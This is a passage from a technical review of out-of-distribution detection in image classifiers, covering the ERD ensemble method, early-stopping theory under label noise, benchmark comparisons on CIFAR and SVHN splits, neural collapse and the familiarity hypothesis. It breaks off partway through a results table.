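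When the inputs in a cluster are identical, the network never fits the wrong labels, and Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak prove that early stopping is then unnecessary. When the inputs differ slightly, their rows in J do too, so differences within a cluster have small but positive singular values. The network can then fit the wrong labels, but it takes many more steps.

A companion theorem describes the same obstacle in terms of how far the weights must move from their starting values. If two inputs lie within ε of each other and their labels differ by δ, fitting both requires moving the weights a distance of order δ/ε, because the network must turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. By contrast, learning the true labels requires a distance of at most a constant times √(K/λ), plus a term that shrinks with ε. This suggests penalising the distance from the starting weights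 as an alternative to early stopping.

Measurements on one real network fit the assumption of a few large singular values and many small ones. Using 10,000 photographs of airplanes and automobiles and a 20-layer network with about 270,000 weights, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak found that only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The pattern was similar before and after training. But these measurements don't show whether the difference between a new class and a known one would lie along the directions with large singular values.

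### A worked example

A simplified case, which does not come from either paper, shows how separation and the number of points affect the order of fitting. It assumes that J stays fixed during training, so the outputs change linearly with the weights. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their rows in J. The case has two clusters of 100 points each. Every point has similarity 1 with itself, 0.99 with the other points in its cluster and r with every point in the other cluster.

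The rate at which the network learns a pattern is the corresponding eigenvalue of JJᵀ. After time t, a fraction e^(−rate × t) of the initial error remains. For label errors within a cluster, the rate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. For the difference between the two clusters, and thus the boundary between them, it is

0.01 + 100(0.99 − r).

| Similarity r between clusters | Rate for the boundary | Rate for label errors | Progress on label errors when the boundary is 95% learned |
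|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 0.01 | 0.06% |
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95% |

Let the first cluster be a known disease with true label −1. Ninety of its images carry that label, and the other ten, which come from the batch, carry c = 1. The second cluster consists of 100 images of the new disease, all with label 1. If all outputs start at zero and r is 0.98, the network classifies every image as ERD needs from about t = 0.12 to t = 59. After that, it gives the ten mislabelled images the label 1. There is plenty of time to stop, even though images of the two diseases are nearly as similar to each other as images of the same disease. At r = 0.99, the two clusters have merged into one and the network never gives the mislabelled images their correct label, so no stopping time works.

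The number of new images also affects how fast the network learns to separate them from images of the known disease. The next table gives this rate for different numbers of new images, with 100 images of the known disease in each case.

| Images of the new disease | Rate at r = 0.5 | Rate at r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 49 | 1.01 |

For a single new image at r = 0.98, the rate is only three times that for label errors, so the network can hardly treat the two differently. A single image at r = 0.5 is still learned 75 times as fast as an error. When the groups are close together or equal in size, the rate is approximately

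‖ḡ_new − ḡ_known‖² / (1/m + 1/n),

where m and n are the numbers of new and known images, and ḡ_new and ḡ_known are the averages of their rows in J. The numerator measures separation, and the denominator shrinks as the groups grow.

Adding mislabelled images to a known cluster does not speed up how the network fits them in the same way, because they remain just as similar to the correctly labelled images around them. But it does shift the cluster's average label. With these two labels, once more than half of the known cluster is labelled c, the network quickly learns c for the whole cluster.

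### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that no point of the new class shares a cluster with a known class other than c. Detection depends on this separation. A new-disease image inside the tuberculosis cluster would have the same position and label as a tuberculosis image mislabelled as influenza in the batch. The network can't fit one without the other, so early stopping would leave both diagnosed as tuberculosis.

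The exception for class c doesn't help detection either. Suppose the new disease shares a cluster with influenza. A copy trained with "influenza" gives the disease that label, and so does a copy trained with "tuberculosis", because the correctly labelled influenza images determine the cluster's label. The copies agree, so ERD misses the disease. Since ERD uses at least two different labels, its guarantee requires the new class to share no cluster with any known class.

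The limit on ε is also far stricter than the requirement that differently labelled centres lie 2ε apart. If the activation in the worked example is φ(z) = z, similarity is the inner product of the inputs, and each point lies about 0.1 from its cluster's centre. At r = 0.5, the centres are almost 1 apart, and the theorem allows an ε of 0.12 times an unspecified constant. At r = 0.98, the centres are only 0.14 apart, so even the 2ε condition fails, and the limit on ε falls to about 0.00005 times the constant. The network still learns the boundary a hundred times as fast as the errors, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

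An experiment by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak supports the same conclusion. They generated 400 points in 20 dimensions, grouped in two clusters with a radius of 0.5, and flipped about 15% of the labels. A network with 1,000 hidden units classified the points well after a few steps and fitted the wrong labels much later. With two clusters and labels one unit apart, δλ²/K² is at most 0.25 for an activation whose slope never exceeds 1, so a radius of 0.5 satisfies the bound only if its unspecified constant is at least 2.

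For photographs or X-rays, the condition on ε would be almost impossible to meet. With five known and five new classes, one cluster per class and δ = 0.5, ε could be at most 0.005 times the constant even at λ = 1, so all images of dogs would have to be nearly identical. Dividing each class into smaller clusters makes the condition harder to meet. If the images of a class vary continuously in q independent ways, the radius that K clusters need to cover them shrinks only as K^(−1/q), while the limit on ε falls at least as fast as K^(−2).

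ERD's experiments also exceed the limit on mislabelled points. With five CIFAR-10 classes as known and five as novel, each known class has 4,000 training images and about 500 in the unlabelled batch. In each known class other than c, about 500 of the 4,500 images are therefore mislabelled, or 11.1%. The closest two of five labels between −1 and 1 can be at most 0.5 apart, so the theorem allows only 6.25%. With 50 known classes from CIFAR-100, the mislabelled share is again 11.1%, but the limit falls to about 0.5%.

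This ceiling is so low partly because the theorem represents classes as positions on a line. If the true label is −1 and 11.1% of a cluster is labelled 1, the average label is −0.78. With five classes, the nearest label is still −1, but only just. With 50 classes, five other labels lie between −1 and the average. A network with a separate output for each class has no such intermediate labels. Its average target is 0.89 for the true class and 0.11 for c, so the true class still has the highest output. This may explain why ERD can tolerate more mislabelled points than the theorem allows. In their restatement, Țifrea and colleagues write the labels as vectors with one entry per class, but the network they describe still has a single output, as in the original proof.

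Unequal cluster sizes are less of an obstacle, since the theorem only requires the relative sizes to stay between two constants. If each CIFAR-10 class forms one cluster, each known cluster has 4,500 images and each new one has 500. But the proof's lower bound on the large singular values shrinks with the square root of c_low, the lower of the two constants, so very small new classes weaken the guarantee. The worked example shows the same dependence on class size.

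The networks also differ. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, trained on all the data at every step. ERD fine-tunes 20-layer image classifiers on batches of 128 images, starting from weights that already assign new images to known classes. Țifrea and colleagues observed that when the new classes resembled the known ones, the network took longer to fit label c on the new images, and validation accuracy began to fall before it had fitted them all. The worked example behaves similarly as r approaches 0.99.

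### Newer results on the order of fitting

In Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's proof, the weights stay close to their starting values, so the network's internal features hardly change. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) drops this restriction for a two-layer convolutional network. One part of each input is a signal, which is +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and the other part is random noise that differs from input to input. Labels flip with a constant probability below one half.

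The paper proves that training has two stages. By the end of the first, the network assigns every input its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the second, it fits a constant share of the mislabelled inputs by memorising their noise. Much as in the cluster argument, the true classes are learned first because all correctly labelled inputs push the weights along μ in the same direction. In high dimensions, the noise of one input is nearly perpendicular to that of another, so the network must learn each input's noise almost entirely from that input.

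The theorem requires n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) to be of constant order, where n is the number of inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise and d its dimension. It also requires d to be at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors. It permits far more label errors than δ/8, which supports the idea that this low limit comes from the earlier proof and not from early stopping itself. But it covers only known classes. A novel class with a signal of its own might behave like another group of consistently labelled inputs, though the paper doesn't prove this. The paper's proof that late training does harm also depends on test inputs that deliberately reuse noise from the training set.

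The usual order does not always hold. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, where the answer is a remainder after division, and found that accuracy on wrong labels could rise before accuracy on correct ones. Inputs that differ by 1 have different answers, so the data do not form clusters with a common label. The paper also trained a three-layer network on images of handwritten digits, where similar images usually do share a label. After the first pass through the data, accuracy was higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones at noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.2.

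The proposed explanation is that each wrongly labelled example individually pushes the weights harder, and that training on all the data at once repeats this push at every update. With smaller groups of examples, as in ERD, the effect weakens or may disappear. The result for digits is also limited to the very start of training. When each update uses all the data, one pass is a single update. The experiment also used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, so Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's theorem doesn't cover it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the examples a network fits first must be correctly labelled or belong to a new class.

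A more serious concern for ERD is that validation accuracy may not reliably show when the network has begun to fit the mislabelled points. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on images of 2,800 correctly labelled cats, 2,800 correctly labelled dogs and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks became worse at distinguishing new cats from new dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks barely got worse, and they reached their best test accuracy after fitting all the random labels. The pattern was the same when the randomly labelled images were of cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

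If ERD's networks behaved like this, validation accuracy might fall only after the network had learned label c for the mislabelled images, or might not fall at all. The worked example has this problem. A new image of the known disease has similarity 0.99 with all 100 images in its cluster, so its output follows the cluster's average and settles near −0.8. The network classifies it correctly even after t = 59, when it has begun to misclassify the ten mislabelled images, so validation accuracy would stay at 100%. Copies trained with different labels would still disagree on known images in the batch, but they could agree on known images that arrive later.

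Boncoraglio and Zdeborová explain in a simplified model when late training does harm. They study a kernel method, in which the similarity between inputs stays fixed during training, as in the worked example. With many inputs in many dimensions, the matrix of similarities behaves like

μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I,

where the rows of X are the inputs and d is their dimension. The first part captures a linear rule that many inputs share. The second lets the method change its output for a single training input without affecting the others. If the second part is too weak relative to the first, fitting random labels distorts the shared rule, and stopping early helps. If it is stronger, predictions on new inputs keep improving until the method has fitted every label. At the boundary between these two regimes, training to the end gives the lowest error of any stopping time and any kernel in the family.

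The model does not explain why large neural networks behave this way, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave that question open. Their experiments use random labels, which push predictions in different directions, whereas ERD gives every image in the batch the same label, c. The prediction for an image that resembles the mislabelled points is therefore more likely to shift towards c under ERD. ERD also fine-tunes for at most about ten passes through the data, compared with up to 1,500 in their experiments. Validation accuracy did start to fall within that time in the training runs that Țifrea and colleagues plotted. A developer using a much larger network would need to check whether it still does.

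### The condition that matters in practice

Țifrea and colleagues consider the theorem's conditions stricter than necessary. They argue that, in practice, the boundary between the new class and the training data only has to be easier to learn than one that fits the mislabelled images. They expect this to be true often for new classes, if the batch contains enough images of the new class.

The hospital could test whether a new class is easier to learn than the mislabelled points by using a disease it already knows, for which it has the true labels. It would retrain the original network without any tuberculosis images, add some of those images to an old batch and run ERD. After each pass through the data, it would record what share of the tuberculosis images and what share of the mislabelled images the network assigns to c. The condition holds if, at some point, the share is high for tuberculosis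 images and still low for mislabelled ones. To find out how many cases ERD needs, the hospital could repeat the test with fewer tuberculosis images. The result applies to a future disease only if that disease differs from the known ones about as much as tuberculosis does.

The formula from the worked example gives a quicker estimate without any fine-tuning. The hospital would compute the average row of J for each group of images before fine-tuning. It would then compare the rate for separating tuberculosis from the most similar known disease with the rate for separating mislabelled images from correctly labelled images of the same disease. The estimate becomes less reliable as J changes during training.

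In a real batch, the hospital does not know which images show the new disease, but it can still check whether the network has begun to fit the mislabelled ones. It could set aside some labelled images of known diseases other than c and add them to the batch with label c, like the rest. Unlike validation images, these are mislabelled training points, so if the network starts to assign c to them, training has gone on too long, even if validation accuracy has not yet fallen.

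## Experiments with held-out classes

Țifrea and colleagues tested ERD on image collections much as the hospital could test it on tuberculosis. They trained on half the classes and treated the other half as novel. Known and novel images then share the same source, size and style, so a detector cannot succeed merely by distinguishing animal photographs from house numbers. In this section, an input is OOD if its class is missing from the training labels, except in the tests on shifted images described below.

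On CIFAR-10, the known classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the novel ones are dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Several novel classes closely resemble a known one. The CIFAR-100 classes are in alphabetical order, so splitting them in half makes maple trees known and oaks novel. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the digits 0 to 4 are known and 5 to 9 are novel.

In each split, ERD received 20,000 labelled training images, 5,000 validation images and an unlabelled batch of 5,000 images, half of them novel. A separate test set of 5,000 images was also half novel. The main results use three copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier. The original network made 100 passes through the labelled data. Each copy then made between one and ten more passes through the labelled data and the relabelled batch, stopping when validation accuracy began to fall. Țifrea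 and colleagues chose ERD's settings by validation accuracy on known classes, without using any examples identified as novel.

These batches are easier for ERD than the hospital's would be. On the CIFAR-10 split, the arbitrary label is correct for about 500 of the 2,500 known images in the batch and wrong for the other 2,000. Novel images therefore outnumber mislabelled known images by five to four. In the hospital example, the mislabelled known images outnumbered the novel ones by seven to one.

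### How ERD compares with other methods

The table gives AUROC, then TNR@95.

| Method | Data beyond the labelled known classes | SVHN split | CIFAR-10 split | CIFAR-100 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | Batch | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.41 |
| Batch-against-training classifier | Batch | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.13 |
| nnPU | Batch and its true novel share | 0.96 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.53 / 0.06 |
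| Maximum classifier discrepancy | Batch, and novel examples for tuning | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.26 |
| Ordinary ensemble | None | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.35 |
| Mahalanobis score | Novel examples for tuning | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.20 |
| Outlier exposure | Known outliers | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.41 | 0.74 / 0.31 |

ERD was the best method on both CIFAR splits and almost matched nnPU on house numbers. Its margin was largest on CIFAR-10, where catching 95% of the 2,500 novel test images meant also flagging about 1,075 of the 2,500 known ones, compared with 1,525 for the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, ERD's AUROC was only 0.03 higher than that of an ensemble that did not use the batch.

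ERD had no advantage in network size, since the ordinary ensemble had five members to ERD's three and several of the other methods used much larger networks. Maximum classifier discrepancy also trains networks to differ on the batch, making one network's predictions confident and the other's uncertain. It did worse than the ordinary ensemble on all three splits, even though it used novel examples for tuning. Țifrea and colleagues attribute this to too little disagreement on novel images.

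Scores are much higher when the novel images come from a different collection. With all of CIFAR-10 known and house numbers as the OOD data, ERD and the batch-against-training classifier each reached 1.00 on both measures, while the ordinary ensemble got 0.92 and 0.78. The Gram method, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal representations, got 1.00 and 0.98 on this task but only 0.67 and 0.15 on the CIFAR-10 split. Near-perfect results on house numbers are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will find trucks among automobiles.

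The exact choice of classes seems to matter less. Țifrea and colleagues also drew six known and four novel CIFAR-10 classes at random, five times. Ensembles of five networks averaged an AUROC of 0.94, with a standard deviation below 0.01. An earlier method that learns from unlabelled data containing new classes had a published result of 0.85 on this task. They also split FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, into two halves chosen to resemble each other, and ERD still reached 0.94.

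### What the learning curves show

Țifrea and colleagues tested directly which images the model fits first. After each training pass, they measured how many of the novel images and how many of the known images in the batch the model assigned the arbitrary label. The hospital could run a similar test with its tuberculosis images.

On the house-number split, the network fitted the novel digits first and reached high accuracy on the arbitrary label for the known digits much later. Validation accuracy began to fall between these two points, after seven passes. Networks also fitted the novel images first in the other plotted runs, including those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These networks and images are far from meeting the conditions of the theorem about clustered data, so the order does not depend on those conditions holding exactly.

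On the CIFAR-10 split, however, validation accuracy began to fall at around the eighth pass, before the network had given the arbitrary label to every novel image. The original network already assigns dogs and trucks to known classes, and training on correctly labelled cats and automobiles reinforces those predictions. The copies therefore still agree on some novel images when training stops, and ERD misses those images.

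If the starting weights cause part of this delay, networks that start from random weights should do better. Training three networks from scratch raised ERD's results on the CIFAR-10 split from 0.89 / 0.57 to 0.94 / 0.70. On CIFAR-100, the gain was smaller, from 0.81 / 0.41 to 0.84 / 0.44. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the networks trained from scratch also trained for 100 passes through the data, including the batch, at a higher initial learning rate.

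### Which parts of the method matter

ERD differs from an ordinary ensemble in how it trains the networks and scores their predictions. Țifrea and colleagues varied both, using five networks throughout. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 split | CIFAR-100 split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary ensemble, pairwise disagreement | 0.80 | 0.76 |
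| ERD, entropy of the average | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| ERD, pairwise disagreement | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With five known classes, all of the gain comes from the training, but with fifty, the same training makes detection worse than in an ordinary ensemble unless the score measures disagreement. On CIFAR-100, the two ERD scores have nearly the same TNR@95 (0.38 for entropy and 0.40 for disagreement), so their large difference in AUROC must come mostly from the known images that both scores flag at this threshold. Entropy ranks these images above a random novel image more than half the time, probably because all the networks are unsure about many of them.

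Adding networks helps only a little. On the CIFAR-10 split, ERD scored 0.89 / 0.55 with two networks, 0.89 / 0.57 with three and 0.90 / 0.57 with four. With five, it scored 0.93 / 0.70 in one experiment and 0.91 / 0.66 in another, so a 0.02 difference in AUROC between two variants means little. The results for two to four networks are averages over three sets of arbitrary labels, and the choice of labels changed the AUROC by about 0.01.

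ERD also improved with larger networks. Five copies of WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million weights compared with ResNet20's 270,000, reached 0.94 / 0.71 on the CIFAR-10 split. This result is relevant to the worry that a large network's validation accuracy may not fall until the network has fitted the mislabelled points. Țifrea and colleagues scored these networks on the batch itself, where copies that had memorised their labels would disagree on known images as much as on novel ones. The high AUROC shows that networks of this size had not memorised the labels.

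Scoring on the batch instead of a separate test set generally made little difference. With five ResNet20 networks, the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 split was 0.93 on both. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.80 on the batch and 0.82 on the test set.

This makes it possible to judge the effect of smaller batches, which Țifrea and colleagues scored only on the batch itself. When they cut the batch to 500 known and 500 novel images, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 on the CIFAR-10 split and from 0.80 to 0.79 on CIFAR-100, but rose from 0.96 to 0.97 on house numbers. They also varied the share of novel images and found that ERD worked over a broad range, including cases with far fewer novel images than training images of any one known class. But they acknowledge that the batch must contain at least a few novel images, which makes ERD unsuitable for finding isolated anomalies.

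### Differences that are not new classes

ERD gives each copy a different label for anything the copy can easily separate from the training data, whatever the reason for the difference. Țifrea and colleagues tested this with a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. Its creators had tried to reproduce the original distribution by drawing new images of the same ten classes from the same large collection of small pictures. When they trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart, its accuracy was 52.9%, close to guessing.

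ERD separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.76, or 0.91 when trained from scratch. The other methods scored between 0.55 and 0.64. Țifrea and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the versions, and it was right 67% of the time on images it hadn't seen. If its scores followed the normal model used earlier, this accuracy would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73. The versions therefore do seem to differ. The 0.91 is harder to interpret because it was measured on the images the networks had trained on.

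Under the label-based definition, all of these detections are false alarms, and so are ERD's detections of CIFAR-10 images with mild corruptions such as noise and blur. ERD distinguished the corrupted images from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary ensemble.

In a related test, the batch contained clean images of the novel classes, but the novel images in the test set were corrupted. On the CIFAR-10 split, ERD's average AUROC was 0.93 for mild corruptions and 0.91 for severe ones, and its lowest for any single corruption was 0.86. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.84 and 0.83, and the lowest value was 0.78. ERD can therefore still recognise a novel class when its images degrade, although the corruption itself may have helped, because the known test images stayed clean. The AUROC of the ordinary ensemble, which had never seen the batch, rose from 0.80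 on clean novel images to 0.85 on severely corrupted ones.

### An independent comparison with fewer novel images

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, reran ERD on the same two CIFAR splits, with fewer novel images in the batch, and compared it with their own method, DCM. The batch and the separate test set each held 2,500 known and 500 novel images. DCM needs only one network, a classifier fine-tuned to give the correct label on the training images and equal probability to every class on all images in the batch.

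The two aims conflict on known images, much as the labels do in ERD. If known images appear equally often in both sets, the loss is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of

(1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ),

where K is the number of known classes and λ is the weight of the batch in the loss. Nothing opposes the push towards equal probabilities on novel images, so every class gets 1/K there. With λ = 0.5, as in the experiments, the highest probability should be 0.73 for a known image and 0.20 for a novel one when K is 5, and 0.67 and 0.02 when K is 50. Like the theorem behind ERD, this argument assumes that known and novel images do not overlap. It also assumes that the network treats similar images alike.

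The next table shows the test set results, again as AUROC and TNR@95. DCM has three variants that performed about equally well, and the table uses the one based on the softmax score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 split | CIFAR-100 split |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score of the original classifier, no batch | 0.76 / 0.21 | 0.75 / 0.31 |
| Batch-against-training classifier | 0.72 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.11 |
| ERD, three networks | 0.79 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.25 |
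| DCM | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.74 / 0.33 |

On the CIFAR-10 split, ERD beat the original classifier by much less than expected from its earlier results. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the original classifier, which had not used the batch. DCM did better than ERD, but on CIFAR-100 it also failed to improve on the original classifier's AUROC. Fine-tuning with DCM also lowered accuracy on the known CIFAR-100 classes from 78.3% to 71.8%.

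The number of novel images cannot fully explain ERD's weaker results, because the small batches of Țifrea and colleagues also contained 500 novel images, and ERD reached 0.87 and 0.79 with them. However, those batches had only 500 known images. On the CIFAR-10 split, about 400 of these were mislabelled, compared with about 2,000 in the batch that Choi and colleagues used. The ratio of mislabelled points to novel images thus rose from 0.8 to 4, which may have narrowed the difference in how the networks fitted the two groups. Choi and colleagues also used three 18-layer networks instead of five 20-layer ones, and a separate test set. Measuring the effect of the ratio would require varying it while keeping everything else the same.

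Choi and colleagues varied the share of novel images in the batch for both splits, and every method they compared improved as that share rose. When the novel images came from other datasets, ERD detected them well even at a small share. With five known images for every novel one, its average AUROC over four such datasets was 0.995 for CIFAR-10 and 0.991 for CIFAR-100. The low scores on held-out classes therefore come from the combination of a small share of novel images and their close resemblance to the known classes.

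A small share of novel images also raises the proportion of alarms that are false. To catch 475 of the 500 novel images in Choi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test set, ERD flags about 1,810 known ones, so 79% of its alarms are false. With the same mix of known and novel images, the TNR@95 of 0.57 that Țifrea and colleagues measured would still make 69% of alarms false. In their own test set, where half the images are novel, 31% are false.

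### Later work and the next unseen class

Newer research on learning with few labels supports the idea that unlabelled data can make networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) describes networks that start from the same weights and train on the same labelled examples but different unlabelled data. Their predictions agree on known classes and diverge on outliers, so the method uses disagreement to detect outliers. Unlike ERD, it does not need to give the whole batch an arbitrary label.

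Other recent tests take their novel images from a separate source, so their results are hard to compare with those from the held-out splits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS, a 2022 method, to photographs of plant diseases. WOODS accepts as little of the batch as it can while limiting false alarms and classification errors on known data, a principle close to that of the batch method of Blanchard and colleagues. The batch mixes plant photographs with images from ImageNet-O, a general collection of OOD pictures, so the test does not show whether WOODS would detect an unseen plant disease. Choi and colleagues had earlier measured an average AUROC of 0.98 for WOODS with CIFAR-100 as the known data, but their novel images also came from other collections.

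Recent near-OOD results without a batch still lie within a narrow range. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) used all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and related classes from other collections as novel. The softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.867 and an ensemble 0.889, while the paper's own method reached 0.879 when trained with blended images. The ensemble of Țifrea and colleagues scored 0.80 on the CIFAR-10 split. Their use of smaller networks and a smaller training set may explain part of the gap, but images from another collection can also differ from CIFAR-10 in ways unrelated to their class.

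Detectors fitted to examples labelled as OOD can learn to recognise such differences, as Lee and Kang (2026) show in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They tested each detector on images from an OOD collection, first after fitting it to other images from the same collection, and then after fitting it only to other OOD collections. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a linear detector that used the classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.945 in the first test and 0.747 in the second. A score that used no OOD data reached 0.808, so fitting to other collections was worse than not fitting. With ImageNet as the known data, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917, while the score that used no OOD data reached 0.891, so the detector kept a small part of its advantage.

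Lee and Kang did not test ERD, so the drops may not be the same size for it. Splitting one collection by class also removes the differences between collections that their detectors learned. But the novel halves of ERD's batch and test set contain the same classes, so a high AUROC means that ERD can recognise new images of dogs and trucks after training on a batch that contains dogs and trucks. To measure how well it finds classes that were not in the batch, one could put dogs, frogs and horses in the batch and keep ships and trucks for the test set. The test with corrupted images doesn't measure this, because the batch already contained every class that ERD had to detect.

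## Where unseen classes fall in trained networks

On the CIFAR-10 split, ERD missed some dogs and trucks because its starting network had already grouped them with known classes. Detectors that use a fixed network's features or class scores have the same problem, since they can use only the differences between inputs that training preserved. In this section, an input is OOD if its class is not among the classifier's training labels.

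### Neural collapse

Late in training, the features of each known class gather around their mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- The features of a class vary less and less around their mean.
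- The class means lie at equal distances from their common centre and as far from one another as possible.
- The last layer's weight vector for a class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

If we measure the class means from their centre and scale them to length 1, the inner product of any two is −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. The means are therefore 120° apart with three classes and just over 90° apart with 100.

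Complete collapse would place all known inputs at K points, so a novel input that landed anywhere else would stand out. An input at the centre would be at distance 1 from every mean, and one halfway between two of 100 means would be 0.71 from the nearest. But collapse describes only the known classes, and if the network maps a novel class onto the mean of a known one, no score based on these features can detect it.

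Training that tightens the known clusters can also pull a novel class towards them. Suppose cats are known, dogs are novel, and their means are one standard deviation apart along one feature direction. Ranking images along this direction gives an AUROC of 0.76. If training reduces the spread of both classes to a quarter and leaves the gap between the means unchanged, the AUROC rises above 0.99. If the gap also shrinks to a quarter, the AUROC stays at 0.76, and if it shrinks to an eighth, the AUROC falls to 0.64.

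Li and colleagues took a classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. It left almost no gap between dogs and cats, because its task did not require one.

### Do tighter clusters help?

Harun and colleagues studied the effect of collapse by discouraging it in one part of a network, the encoder, and building it into another, the projector. The encoder turns an image into features. An extra term in its training loss rewards distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour, which keeps the clusters from shrinking to points. The projector has two layers whose weights form the evenly spread arrangement described above and stay fixed during training. A final layer then assigns the class.

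The known data were 100 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images came from eight other collections, including ones of birds, flowers and aircraft. The table shows the average share of OOD images that the detector accepted as known when it accepted 95% of known images. Lower spread means tighter clusters. The last column measures how useful the features are for learning new classes, using the error rate of a small classifier trained on them to sort the OOD images into their own classes.

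| Network and part | Spread within classes | OOD images accepted | Error in learning new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-T, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-T, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the tighter features were better for detection and worse for learning new classes. Harun and colleagues also compared individual layers of VGG17 and found a correlation of 0.77 between the degree of collapse and detection. However, layers differ in other ways besides how tightly they cluster the known classes, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of collapse.

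The paper's comparisons between different versions of VGG17 are more informative. The next table lists them from the tightest clusters to the loosest.

| Version of VGG17 | Spread within classes | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wider fixed projector | 0.32 | 69.7% |
| Fixed projector with one layer | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| Standard fixed projector | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% |
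| Fixed projector without length normalisation | 0.58 | 68.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 94.9% |

Tightness alone does not determine detection, since the last column does not rise steadily. The one-layer projector has tighter clusters than the standard projector but accepts far more OOD images. In the smallest network, ViT-T, the full method accepted 83.2% of OOD images, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary ViT-T, even though its clusters were slightly looser.

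The ordinary networks were also weak baselines. The ordinary VGG17 accepted 94.9% of OOD images and the ordinary ResNet18 accepted 97.4%, while a detector that flagged images at random would accept 95%. Even the best version accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images.

Two further results suggest that detection also depends on what the network keeps before it tightens the clusters. The loss term that spreads out the encoder's features lowered the share of OOD images accepted at the projector from 67.5% to 65.1%. Replacing batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from a whole group of images, also loosened the encoder's clusters and lowered the share from 69.5% to 65.1%. An encoder with more varied features may retain differences that the projector can use to separate OOD images from the known clusters.

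### The familiarity hypothesis

Novel images that fall outside the known clusters often lie near the centre of feature space. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and found that images of the other four mostly lay between the six clusters. Images of known classes averaged about ten features with an activation above 1, compared with six for images of novel classes.

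Their explanation is that detectors based on class scores respond mainly to missing familiar features, and hardly at all to new ones. The score of a class is a weighted sum of feature activations, and the detector flags an image when its largest class score is low. Suppose ten features each add 1 to the score for influenza. An X-ray of a new disease that activates six of them scores 6 and looks unfamiliar. An X-ray of another new disease that activates all ten, but also shows a shadow that no feature responds to, scores 10, the same as a typical case of influenza.

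To find out which features lower the score, Dietterich and Guyer had to identify the features that respond to the object in an image rather than to its background. They used photographs in which people had outlined each object. They blurred the object but not the background and recorded how each feature's activation changed. If a feature's activation fell, it had been responding to something in the object.

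The classifier was trained on eight classes, including dogs, trains and airplanes, and tested on images that included seven novel classes, such as cats, buses and cars. One novel image had the lowest top class score. Compared with a typical known image, its score was 6.2 lower because of features that respond to known objects and count in favour of the predicted class. It was another 1.1 lower because of features that are normally inactive when the known object is present and count against the class when active. The remaining object-related features contributed less than 0.2. Across all 857 novel images, the first group of features accounted for nearly all the variation in how novel an image appeared. These features were more active in the most familiar-looking novel images than in a typical known image.

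This is good evidence about what changes the largest class score. But features that do not affect that score could still contain signs of novelty, and the blurring test does not check for them.

### Three predictions and a blind spot

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the largest class score would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance using all features and weights them the same way for every class. The table gives AUROCs.

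| Known and novel classes | Largest class score | Softmax score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
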